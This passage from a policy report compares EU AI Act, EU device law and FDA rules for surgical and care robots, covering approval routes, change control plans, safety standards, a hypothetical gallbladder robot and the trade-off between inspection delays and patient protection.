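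The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for convenience, automation or service efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people. That exception will often apply to robots, since the same software can determine both speed and safety. A program that shortens a surgical arm's path is meant to improve performance, but an error in it could send the arm through a blood vessel.

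Delivery robots normally count as machinery rather than medical devices. The European Union took machinery out of the direct scope of most AI Act duties, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### Whether the device reform would change this

Medical devices nearly underwent the same change. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included an amendment to move them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, they would apply to medical devices in Section B only if the Commission adopted a further act to introduce them.

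Medical Device Network reports that Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply. The industry association MedTech Europe acknowledges that the Council prevailed, so devices stayed in Section A.

The separate reform of device law has reopened the question. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report by Calea Europeană. The committee wants to remove AI requirements that duplicate device law and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

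The proposed reform would also exempt some updates from a complete reassessment, and it might let manufacturers support a safety claim with published studies that have not been peer reviewed. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, so the dates in the table still apply.

Specialists disagree about how much a move to Section B would matter. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says that developers would have faced the same requirements either way, because the AI duties would have become part of device law. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes a weaker obligation. Under the Commission's proposal, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further acts, so it could omit some of them. For machinery, the Omnibus set a deadline and required a consistent level of protection. Without similar terms for devices, a medical robot could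 go for years without a specific oversight duty.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it can limit because other product laws protect people equally well. Article 9 is a plausible candidate, at least for physical risks. Article 14 is harder to limit on this basis because device law has no general requirement that a person be able to overrule the device.

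### American routes to market

Most surgical robots reach the American market through a 510(k) notification to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

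The predicate in this comparison may never have been through a clinical trial, and a series of small differences can lead from a simple tool to a very different machine. Manufacturers usually don't have to show that a robot gives better results than surgery by hand. ROBODOC, which had failed to win American approval in the 1990s, received 510(k) clearance in 2008.

In February 2019, the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for preventing or treating cancer. Its reviews had generally compared complications over 30 days, but cancer can return years later.

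If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. The FDA then considers whether the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. In 2017 it granted such a request for AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet within an area the surgeon has marked. The manufacturer had compared it with the standard operation in a randomised trial of 181 men. But a device authorised this way can serve as a predicate, so a later competitor may need much less evidence.

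The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Manufacturers that keep improving their software would have to make repeated submissions under these routes. American law has therefore allowed predetermined change control plans since December 2022. In these plans, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

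For example, the maker of a gallbladder robot could plan to retrain it on more organs and release an update only if it passed a fixed test. But if the test measured only completed operations, the company could release an update that saved a minute but cut closer to the main bile duct. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes that the first assessment already covers don't count as a substantial modification.

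### How much autonomy the FDA has cleared

The 2024 review by Lee and colleagues shows that surgical robots cleared through these routes had little autonomy. They searched FDA databases in December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots cleared since 2015. On their scale, 86% were at level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who keeps control. Three robots (6%) reached level 3, and none went higher. The FDA listed only two of the 49 as using machine learning, though more companies advertised it. Most of the robots used the 510(k) route, but a growing number used De Novo.

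The count is three years old and leaves out later clearances, such as Neptune Medical's colonoscopy robot, if that robot is considered surgical. The FDA doesn't assign levels of autonomy, so someone would have to classify each robot again to update the count. Regulators could make this much easier by asking manufacturers to state which decisions a robot makes and which it leaves to the surgeon.

### What the robot safety standards limit

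Technical standards turn general duties into requirements that a laboratory can test. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards, but doing so is the usual way to convince a regulator that they have met those duties.

The international standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, appeared in 2019 and covers dangers such as unintended movement, electrical currents between instruments, and faults that leave an instrument inside the patient. Manufacturers have to identify the robot's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. In practice, the standard limits how the machine may fail but sets no minimum success rate for operations and no maximum level of autonomy. A robot that meets it can still cut the wrong tube without any mechanical fault.

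The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It excludes medical devices, so the same robotic arm may be covered or excluded depending on the purpose its manufacturer declares. ISO's revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general.

Under the 2014 edition, manufacturers assess hazards that include collisions, loss of balance, wrong autonomous decisions and mental stress, then reduce them by limiting the robot's speed, force or working area. The standard leaves many of these limits to the manufacturer's assessment, which suits machines as different as a delivery cart and a walking aid. But a care home can't tell from compliance alone how close a robot will come to a resident.

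### One imagined robot under each set of rules

Suppose a company builds a faster version of SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, that needs 200 seconds for its 17 steps, while a surgeon needs 300. If a surgeon approves every step, at five seconds each, the total is 285 seconds. If the surgeon approves only the two cuts, the total is 210 seconds. The company wants to sell the robot with all 17 approvals now and drop 15 of them later.

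| Question | EU device law | AI Act, from August 2028 | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the robot help patients? | The company needs clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks | The risk must be acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't mention benefits | The company shows equivalence to a predicate or, under De Novo, that probable benefits outweigh probable risks |
| Are the 17 approvals enough? | They are a protective measure, so safer design comes first | They can provide human oversight if surgeons can use them effectively | The company would have to test whether surgeons can use them safely |
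| Can the company drop 15 of them? | A notified body would probably have to assess the change | It needs a new assessment unless the first one covered the change | It would probably need a new submission |

A notified body could ask why the company relies on a surgeon to catch a misplaced clip if a better sensor or a protective boundary could prevent it. The company couldn't justify this by saying that relying on the surgeon costs less. Saving 15 seconds per operation would also do little to justify any added risk, because 15 seconds less under anaesthetic hardly helps the patient.

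In the United States, the company would first look for a predicate. Robots that a surgeon steers have a similar purpose, but a robot that chooses its own movements probably raises different safety questions, so De Novo seems the more likely route. A change plan could cover retraining the image software, but it probably couldn't cover removing the 15 approvals, because that would change who makes the decisions.

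None of these rules specifies how many approvals the robot should request. The company proposes a number and has to defend it with evidence. Because surgeons may approve requests by habit, the most useful evidence would come from a simulator in which the robot occasionally reaches for the wrong tube. If surgeons caught more errors with two requests than with 17, the two-request design would be both faster and safer.

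### Delay and protection

The argument against additional oversight duties is that delaying a good robot also harms patients. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with two laws makes regulation complex and delays market access. The legislators conceded in the Omnibus that the burden had been heavier than expected. There may also be too few inspectors. Team-NB fears that notified bodies for medical devices will need a new designation under the AI Act. The deadline to apply is 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

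TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, argued the opposite on the day of the committee's vote, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and device companies save money by avoiding them. Independent inspection also does not guarantee safety, as ROBODOC showed.

The value of a check depends on how likely it is to find a serious flaw. In an invented example, surgeons injure the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder operations, and a good robot would injure it in 2. Hospitals would use the robot for 20,000 operations a year, so a six-month delay for the check would lead to ten avoidable injuries. But if the robot has a hidden flaw and injures the duct in 6 of every 1,000 operations, a year of use would cause 60 extra injuries before hospitals withdrew it.

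If the check always finds the flaw, it prevents more injuries than it causes when the chance of the flaw is above one in seven. If the harm took nine years to discover, about as long as German hospitals used ROBODOC before the Honl trial appeared, that threshold would fall to just under 2%.

This argument supports checks that find flaws, but not documenting the same risk twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* reasonably asks for an efficient system that still assures patients of robust requirements throughout a product's life. Much of that may already be possible, since Team-NB notes that the law provides for one integrated assessment under the AI Act and device law. The best reform would keep that single assessment and include the oversight requirements in full. Dropping them would save time but remove the part of the AI Act that device law covers least.

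### Values the rules barely measure

A lifting robot could pass all these tests and still leave its users feeling handled like luggage, as a care worker at Sakura put it. Device law weighs health benefits against harms, and a loss of dignity that causes no illness doesn't obviously count as a harm. The AI Act mentions fundamental rights, which include dignity. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess an AI system's effect on those rights before using it, but it doesn't cover robots that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

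Manufacturers may submit studies to the FDA of which risks patients would accept for which benefits. In 2015 the agency considered such a survey when it approved Maestro, an implant for weight loss. A colonoscopy company could use the same method to find out how many people would accept more pain for a shorter examination. These studies are voluntary. They also describe a group, so the doctor still has to find out what each patient wants. Certification doesn't replace the warning about unknown risks that the German court required for new methods.

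Device approval is even less suited to protecting a resident's wish for human contact. Whether residents lose contact depends on how a care home uses the time a robot saves, and a regulator can't find that out by testing a hoist. Care home inspectors could record how much time residents spend with staff before and after the home starts using a robot, and whether residents who ask for help from a person get it.
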